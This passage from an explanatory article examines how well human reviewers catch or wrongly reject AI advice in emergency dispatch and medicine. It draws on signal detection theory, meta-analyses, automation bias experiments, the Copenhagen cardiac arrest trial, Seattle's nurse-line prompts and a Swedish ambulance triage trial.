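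Benefit offices can recheck their files without time pressure, but a second listener who searched the calls without an alert for cardiac arrests would usually find them too late. At the hypothetical centre with 10,000 calls, ten of the 9,415 calls without an alert are cardiac arrests, or about one in 940.

### When both make the same mistakes

Even a reviewer who sees every case adds little if she is wrong about the same cases as the system. Suppose each would be wrong 10% of the time working alone. If their errors always coincide, she catches none of the system's mistakes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and in theory she could catch nine out of ten of the system's mistakes.

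The reviewer also has to know when to trust her own judgement over the system's. She and the system disagree in 18% of cases, and each is right in half of those. If she always trusts her own judgement, she corrects the system in 9% of cases and overrides its correct advice in another 9%, so decisions are no more accurate overall. To do better, she needs some sign of when her judgement is more likely to be right, such as having heard the patient speak.

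In an example from Lehner and colleagues' paper, a 70% accurate aid and a 60% accurate user err independently, so at least one of them is right 88% of the time. If the aid is instead right whenever the user is, that figure falls to 70%, and even a perfect choice between their answers cannot improve on the aid alone. Lehner and colleagues concluded that designing aids to imitate human experts may be a mistake.

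Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants watched for abnormal readings with an automatic alarm while doing a second task. The alarm and the person used the same, partly different or entirely different information. The more their information overlapped, the worse they were together at distinguishing normal from abnormal states, and the alarm did not always help enough to justify the trouble it caused. Elvers and Elrif thought the overlapping conditions were probably closer to real life.

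Gunshot analysts seem prone to repeating the software's mistakes, since they listen to the same recording that it classified. A firework echoing between two buildings may fool both the analyst and the software. Telephone workers often have more information to work with. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a hotline where call workers sometimes saw a miscalculated risk score. They were more likely to override the score when it was badly wrong, because they could draw on other information about the case.

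### Where to set the alarm

The arithmetic above treats the system's error rate as given, but someone chose how readily it raises an alert. Signal detection theory describes that choice. Each call produces some evidence of an emergency. Real emergencies produce more on average than other calls, but the two groups overlap. The gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and indicates how well a detector can tell them apart. A separate threshold determines how much evidence triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, but doesn't change d′.

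Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to an automatic alarm and a person who investigates when it sounds, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room. Both receive noisy, partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best balance of detections and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the alarm and the person together. The best setting depends on how the person monitors and how much other work they have, so adjusting the threshold to the person's workload can greatly improve joint performance.

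For example, the hypothetical centre's system flags 90 of 100 cardiac arrests and 5% of other calls, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. With a lower threshold, the same system might flag 97 arrests and 15% of other calls, giving the reviewer 1,582 alerts to judge instead of 585. If she still rejected only 10% of the true alerts, she would accept 87 arrests, compared with 81 before. But if the extra work made her dismissive and she rejected 20%, she would accept only 78, so the centre would detect fewer arrests than before even though its software had become more sensitive.

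Designers may do better to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare, but their own experiments suggested otherwise. Student pilots did a steering task while a display warned them of approaching aircraft. The display made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and sixteen false alarms in another. Pilots with the second version complied less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. However, more than half of the aircraft they met were on a conflicting course. Cardiac arrests are far rarer among emergency calls, so lowering the alert threshold there adds many more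 false alarms for each arrest it finds.

The same theory limits how much a reviewer can add when she examines every case herself. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, concluded that combining a user with an aid often adds little to what the better of the two could do alone. They derived an approximation in which the pair can reach a d′ of at most about √(a² + b² − 0.3ab), where *a* is the user's d′ and *b* is the aid's. This assumes that their errors are independent and that the aid's threshold suits the pair. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 could raise the d′ of the centre's system from 2.9 to about 3.1, and one as good as the system could raise it to about 3.8.

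To reach that ceiling, she would have to require less evidence of an emergency when the system has raised an alert and more when it has not. Earlier research summarised in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that people adjust in this direction, but not far enough.

### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

The largest body of evidence comes from outside emergency work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

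They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap in average performance measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Results varied widely around the average. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among set options, the kind of task most like dispatch. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could have been due to chance. Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a bigger difference. Combining the two gained 0.46 over the people alone when people were better, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

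In two tasks with the same experimental design, the AI was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so their involvement raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. At classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which cut the error rate to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, human reviewers are less likely to remain useful as AI systems overtake them, unless the reviewers have information the systems lack.

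An ambulance service might care more about the gain over people alone. If the law or its own policy bars software from deciding, the realistic alternative to a dispatcher with AI is a dispatcher without it. Most of the experiments also used a single performance measure, such as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth keeping even when the AI is more accurate on average, if she prevents rare but exceptionally harmful errors.

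Later work has partly qualified the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Better AI has not eliminated the loss, though. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall estimate comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a reason to consider alternatives to having one party check the other's complete answer.

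Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people too little chance to learn. They found that only ten of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30, though this estimate rests on 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. When they got explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better one alone by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Dispatchers mostly work without such feedback, because they often never learn what was wrong with the patient.

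## Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

In studies that plant wrong advice, the share people catch ranges from about 20% among inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms to 83% among intensive care doctors who had examined a simulated patient and chosen a dose before seeing the AI's. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, because it would be unethical to send a dispatcher false advice during a real cardiac arrest.

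A catch rate means little unless we know how often reviewers would make the same mistakes without the software. If a dispatcher accepts a wrong suggestion to let a caller wait, the software may have misled her, or she may have been about to make the same mistake herself. The centre would have done better without the software only in the first case.

### How wrong advice gets through

Suppose that in the kitchen call the software had reported no sign of cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher had seen this before making up her own mind. Her judgement would start from the software's answer and not move far enough from it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The father's snoring would sound more like breathing to her, and she might not ask the question that would show it wasn't.

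People who commit to an answer first seem harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their judgement to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. That is about 7% of all assessments, and the rate was about the same with and without time pressure. It understates how often wrong advice misled experts who had been right, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

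Checking also takes effort, and people can avoid it by accepting the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a small experiment with pilots. In one scenario, they had to divert to another airport, and Hanover was a poor choice because of its traffic. One of eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of eight who saw the AI recommend it. The groups were so small that the true increase could be anything from almost none to nearly fortyfold.

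A system that has usually been right gives its users less reason to check. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figure fell from 82% to 46%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, however, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

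### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a decision much closer to dispatch. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police.

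The researchers randomly varied the man's race (white or African-American) and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim or did not mention religion. Because the summaries were otherwise the same, a consistent difference in how often participants called the police would reveal a bias rather than a response to the facts.

One group decided without advice. The other four saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. For two of those groups, the researchers had trained the model to suggest the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. The advice was worded either as a recommendation to call for police help or as a flag, which stated only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. No flag appeared when the model's output favoured medical help.

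The table gives the number of people in each group and two odds ratios. The first compares the odds of calling the police on an African-American man with the odds for a white man. The second compares the odds for a Muslim man with the odds for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Clinicians | African-American | Muslim | Non-experts | African-American | Muslim |
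|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 102 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 108 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 87 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 114 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 90 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 103 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 94 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 79 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 97 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for the biased recommendation differ significantly from 1. For example, if clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men in the same situations.

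Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias without advice, but both did when given the biased recommendation, and the clinicians' expertise did not significantly reduce the effect. Participants also had little chance of noticing the model's bias, because nobody saw the same summary twice with the man's identity changed.

The bias disappeared when the model only flagged a risk of violence, partly because participants gave the flags less weight. A recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, whether the model was biased (odds ratio 2.82) or not (2.74). An unbiased flag raised the odds by a factor of 1.57, and a biased one had no detectable effect. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have noticed that the biased model called for the police unreasonably often. Non-experts largely ignored both kinds of flag. If a centre replaced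 recommendations with flags, its staff might therefore pay less attention to correct advice too.

The protection is also less certain than the table suggests. For clinicians who saw biased flags, the 95% confidence interval for African-American men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so the experiment does not rule out that the flags had as large an effect as the recommendation.

Participants read summaries with no time limit, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. A dispatcher has less time but can hear the caller and ask questions. The summaries also stated the man's race, which may have made participants more careful, so the apparent lack of bias without AI may not hold on real calls. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but participants saw only a short piece of advice, and a better model with the same bias could have produced the same words.

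Since the summaries had no official right answers, the experiment shows how far advice can skew decisions but doesn't give a catch rate.

### Errors that outlast the advice

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants decided whether images of fictitious tissue showed a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The right answer was therefore visible on the screen. The simulated AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but misclassified every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

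In the first experiment, 84 students working alone misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten samples with that mix, while 85 students with the AI misclassified 2.2. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples. The gap was larger in the second experiment, which had 199 online participants. Those working alone misclassified 6% of the critical samples, while those with the AI misclassified 35%, a catch rate of 65%. The assisted group also made more errors on the last five critical samples than on the first five, possibly because people checked less as they got used to the advice.

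After the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of the critical samples, compared with 5% for people who had worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, the assisted group got 37% wrong with the AI and 33% wrong afterwards. They also tended to repeat the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

Starting without the AI did not protect people from its mistakes. In the third experiment, participants who did so got 7% of the critical samples wrong on their own and 37% once they could see the AI's labels. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either, since about 81% of participants said they had detected some. Vicente and Matute suggest two reasons the errors lasted. People may need time to return to careful checking, or they may have learned a false rule from the AI. If the second is right,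 staff at a dispatch centre could keep making a faulty system's mistakes for a while after it was withdrawn.

These participants were students and online volunteers judging coloured squares, with no patient at risk. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who learned the outcome of each decision would do better. In the study, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw immediately whether each patient recovered.

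The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct rating was 50 for both. Their choices helped hide the error. Because they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The label therefore looked accurate to anyone who counted recoveries without checking who had received the drug.

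In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, yet they still rated it 67.6 and 47.2. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor facing an unknown disease may reasonably defer to a system she assumes has passed earlier tests. But the result makes it seem less likely that feedback alone would teach dispatchers to spot bad advice. If a centre mostly learns what happened to patients whose calls raised an alert, its staff could draw the same false conclusion.

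### Planted errors in emergency medicine

Data on how often dispatchers catch wrong advice are hard to find, but three recent experiments deliberately put errors in medical advice. In the first, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians in nine US states received written cases of acute respiratory failure based on real hospital patients. This condition is dangerous, has several possible causes and is often treated incorrectly. An AI model scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

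When the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its scores chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without it. Those who saw the scores therefore caught about half of the errors. The bad advice accounts for 12 percentage points of their 50% error rate, since clinicians without the model chose wrongly 38% of the time. The true catch rate may be slightly lower, because about 11% of the predictions treated as wrong in this comparison were correct.

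The model scored diagnoses but did not recommend treatments. Its output was closer to the flags in the mental health experiment than to the recommendations, yet it still misled clinicians. The wording of advice may matter less when the step from diagnosis to treatment is obvious.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations.

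Physicians whose AI recommendations contained errors in three cases named the right diagnosis first 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations. If the errors lowered accuracy only in those three cases, the first group got about 62% of them right. These physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, far longer than dispatchers have, and did not have to use the AI.

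Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to the pace of an emergency. They asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma specialists to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each online case, a recorded voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half while a clock counted down. Participants then had 30 seconds to finish. In half the cases, two recommendations from a simulated AI appeared when the voice stopped. Each participant received twelve recommendations, three of them wrong.

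The results cover 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation. In 31 of them, the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, the final answer was right 36 times, a catch rate of 51%.

Participants mostly missed the errors because they had already made the same ones themselves, and automation bias explained very few of the wrong answers. In 26 of the 34 wrong answers, the participant had chosen the wrong option before seeing the advice and kept it. Only two switched to a wrong answer afterwards. The researchers had planted the errors in borderline cases, and participants were right only about 55% of the time without AI support.

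Recommendations improved decisions overall in this experiment, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Correct recommendations led participants to correct a wrong answer 15 times. Deciding early seems to have protected the specialists from bad advice, but it also meant they skipped about a third of the good advice.

### What successful reviewers knew

The 83% catch rate comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study of 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommendation. The doctor also said whether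 they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. Doctors stopped the unsafe recommendations 83% of the time, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead. The nurse then tried up to three times to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe doses, and two of the 38 doctors, both junior, did.

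Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. After an unsafe recommendation, these doctors looked more at the AI's screen, but not more at its explanations or at the patient's monitor or chart. They probably caught the errors by comparing the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen, and didn't need to examine the patient again.

Conditions were favourable, because the doctors had no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. The participants also stopped 29% of the safe doses, so they were less than three times as likely to stop an unsafe dose as a safe one. If stopping a safe dose did as much harm as letting an unsafe one through, such a reviewer would improve decisions only when more than about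 a quarter of the AI's doses were unsafe. But stopping a safe dose may do little harm if the doctor's own dose is sound.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines real decisions by hotline workers who overrode miscalculated risk scores. The workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and a technical fault had fed wrong information into their scores, which run from 1 to 20. Among calls that displayed a score from 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. These choices appear to have been right, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

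Workers' extra knowledge helped them catch scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. The highest scores came with a label that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed to drop the case. Workers closed 34% of all calls with this label, and 43% of those that should not have had it.

The score did not reflect what the reviewers had heard from the caller or the correct information they could still find in the county's records. A dispatcher who gets a cardiac arrest alert has only part of that advantage. She can question the caller, but the software works from the same call, and she seldom has a second source to check within seconds.

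The hotline workers had also learned to judge calls from the records before the county introduced the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the open question of whether staff hired afterwards would catch as many errors, but cannot answer it. Dispatch centres will face the same question as they hire people who have never taken a call without an AI system on the screen.

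## Do reviewers reject correct advice?

Reviewers do reject correct advice, though the best-known trial is weaker evidence of this than is often assumed. Dispatchers in Copenhagen missed 7% of cardiac arrests that an alert had correctly flagged on their screens. Swedish ambulance dispatchers rejected 19% of a model's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Both figures come from randomised trials on live calls, in which researchers hid the advice in about half of the cases and compared the results.

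### The Copenhagen trial

Nurses and paramedics at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people, answer about 130,000 emergency calls a year. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) gave these dispatchers a machine-learning model that recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

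The alert was a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen. She could ignore it, but if she accepted it, her instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. In the control group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it.

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The centre received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of these entered the trial. Most were false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues excluded every alert that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry did not confirm, along with some other calls, such as those where someone had started resuscitation before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

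| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For recognition, the P value was .15, so a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if the alerts had no effect.

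Blomberg and colleagues compared the model alone with the dispatchers on all the calls the model processed, 1,110 of which concerned a cardiac arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

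The 2.2-percentage-point gap in specificity amounts to roughly 3,700 extra false alarms, because fewer than one call in a hundred concerned a cardiac arrest.

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but more than 90% of those in the trial, which included only arrests that the model had flagged. Unless the two figures count recognition differently, dispatchers must have recognised very few of the arrests that the model missed. A later analysis of the model's errors supports this. According to Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, the model tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or faced a language barrier, any of which could also mislead a dispatcher.

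### What obeying every alert would have cost

Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with the alert shown and 32 with it hidden. If they had seen and followed every alert, they would have found all 54.

They would also have followed 4,283 false alerts. In 2,764 of those calls, the dispatcher had sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway, perhaps because the patient was gravely ill in some other way. In the other 1,519 calls, they would have sent an extra full response, or about 28 for every additional arrest recognised.

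That is three extra responses a day over 16 months. Ambulance trips with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Most people would probably accept that increase for the sake of 54 cardiac arrests, but the percentage counts only ambulances. The full response also requires a physician-staffed vehicle, and a city probably has fewer of those to spare.

Many patients also die even when their arrest is recognised. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) cites registries around the world in which between 3.1% and 20.4% of patients survive to hospital discharge or to 30 days. If recognition during the call raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, an invented figure, about three more of the 54 patients would survive, and each additional survivor would require more than 500 extra responses.

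However, obeying the alerts would have saved time in arrests that dispatchers did recognise. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers would have recognised arrests 20 seconds sooner on average, and callers could have started chest compressions earlier. The figure of 28 responses per arrest excludes this benefit.

### Did dispatchers ignore good advice?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers apparently "did not comply with alerts", and said they should have given the dispatchers more training. The trial has become a standard example of staff ignoring a superior machine.

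The recognition figures only weakly support that reading. With the alert on screen, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests, so they failed to act on at most 22 correct alerts, or about 7%. The rate of wrongful overrides may be lower still, because a dispatcher concentrating on a frantic caller might not have noticed the message.

The trial also had little chance of detecting a realistic benefit. Blomberg and colleagues made it large enough to detect a gain of ten percentage points, the difference between the model and dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added at most 9.5 points.

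Dispatchers missed 6.9% of arrests with alerts and 9.5% without them. If that difference is real, the alerts prevented more than a quarter of the misses. However, the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from 1.6 percentage points worse to 6.8 points better, which is consistent with both no benefit and a substantial one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points, the trial would have needed roughly 1,750 arrests in each group, more than five times as many as it had.

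The timings are better evidence that dispatchers held back from acting on the alert. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert when it was shown to them, and 22 seconds after it when it was hidden. If they had sent help as soon as they saw the alert, the gap would have been almost zero, so most of them seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were satisfied.

Dispatchers had good reason to distrust the alerts, since 82% of the 2,581 assigned to their screens were false. The whole centre saw about five alerts a day, about one of them true, so each dispatcher had few chances to learn what a good alert looked like. Dispatchers couldn't infer anything from the absence of an alert either, because the model might have detected nothing suspicious, the call might have been in the control group, or the server might have been down.

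Other features of the trial make the alerts' effect hard to judge. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call. If the alerts taught them which phrases to listen for, they would have recognised more arrests when the alert was hidden, and the comparison would understate the benefit. The main result also leaves out false alerts, so it doesn't show how many of these the dispatchers accepted. Without a catch rate to compare with the 7%, we can't tell whether the dispatchers' caution did more good than harm.

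Puticiu and colleagues made the opposite mistake in their literature review. They wrote that the trial "further validated" live support from the model, and quoted the 93.1% and 90.5% as though the difference were established. They also described the trial as covering 169,049 calls, although the comparison is based on 654.

### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's dispatchers use software from Corti, the Danish company whose technology researchers had studied in Copenhagen. The Seattle software prompts dispatchers to send less help, whereas the Copenhagen alerts prompted them to send more. It analyses every medical 911 call and suggests which callers could go to a nurse line in Texas instead of getting an ambulance straight away. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the caller to a clinic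 in an Uber or order an ambulance.

With these prompts, unlike cardiac arrest alerts, accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice. A dispatcher who rejects a correct prompt sends an ambulance to someone who could have managed without it, but if she accepts a wrong one, a seriously ill person may wait for hours. An ambulance service might therefore reasonably want its dispatchers to reject these prompts freely, even though the same habit would be dangerous with cardiac arrest alerts.

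Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Live prompts began in December 2023. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers keep "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The lack of a penalty removes one pressure to agree with the software.

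Even so, transfers to the nurse line increased. In a Corti press release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, credited the technology with a 50% rise. The department later corrected the figure to 32%.

A 32% rise is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts appeared, how many of them dispatchers accepted, and what else changed at the same time. Suppose the city used to transfer 1,000 callers a year and now transfers 1,320. The extra 320 might be people with minor complaints who used to get ambulances they didn't need, or some might be seriously ill people whom dispatchers would have judged correctly without the prompt.

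The prompts had the narrower purpose of making dispatchers more consistent. Some used the nurse line much more than others, and Sayre hoped that shared advice would reduce the difference, but he told a symposium in 2025 that it hadn't. If every dispatcher had followed every prompt, their transfer rates should have converged, so they probably differ in how readily they accept the advice. Some may rely on the system too much and others too little. Sayre still considered the system validated and wanted to use it on more serious calls.

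In May 2026, the department had no figures on whether the prompts improved or worsened outcomes for callers. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that University of Washington researchers were evaluating the program by September. A useful measure would be how often nurses order an ambulance for a caller whom a prompt had helped to divert, and how long that caller then waits. But when the department introduced the nurse line in 2022, it exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from the city's time standards and stopped tracking them. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that these calls "are now out of our system". A dispatcher who accepts a bad prompt may therefore never learn that the patient waited for hours.

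The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026 after Beekman's reporting. Its chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits, which AMR would have to agree to. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the dispatchers' control over the final decision, saying "humans must be in the loop" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). Nobody has published evidence on how well the dispatchers tell bad prompts from good ones.

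### A death that came before the prompts

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022 and was sent to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, called back several times and was found dead in her apartment, having received no care. Her estate sued the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026, but the agreement is confidential (EMS1, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*, 2026), which limits what the public can learn from the case.

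The AI prompts began more than a year after that wait, so they did not cause it. Some accounts have linked the two. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the consequences of the software. Her case still shows what can happen to someone who goes to the nurse line by mistake, and the prompts now help decide who goes there.

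The 2019 memo on bias gave the department an early warning about who might be most at risk. The technology officer behind it also recommended ways to reduce the danger, including a plan to share details with the public. According to *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (The Daily Chronicle, 2026), those recommendations apparently led to almost no action. Constantin (2026) reported in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the software also did not go through review under the city's surveillance ordinance. To test for the bias the memo described, the department would need to compare prompts, overrides and outcomes across groups of callers.

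### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

A Swedish trial shows more clearly what dispatchers gain and lose by rejecting advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) examined situations in which at least two patients were waiting and one ambulance had become free. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance, but not urgently.

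The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on her screen and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model was confident and orange if it was less confident. It had calculated the scores from the patient's details, the answers recorded during the call and the nurse's typed notes. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose whom to help first. In the other half, she and the nurses chose without seeing the scores.

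Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured by the crew on arrival and summarised in a standard score called NEWS. Ties counted as correct. The trial covered 1,245 choices at two dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024.

| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Staff alone | 62.5% |
| Staff with the model's advice | 68.3% |
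| Model's advice followed every time | 72.2% |

Advice improved the staff's choices, and following it every time would apparently have improved them further. Spangler and colleagues calculated the last row after the trial.

Dispatchers followed the advice in 80.9% of the 660 cases where they saw it. Dispatchers in the control group, who didn't see the model's choice, made the same choice 54.0% of the time, so seeing the advice changed decisions. If the dispatchers who saw the advice had also followed it in the roughly 126 cases where they rejected it, they would have made about 26 more correct choices overall.

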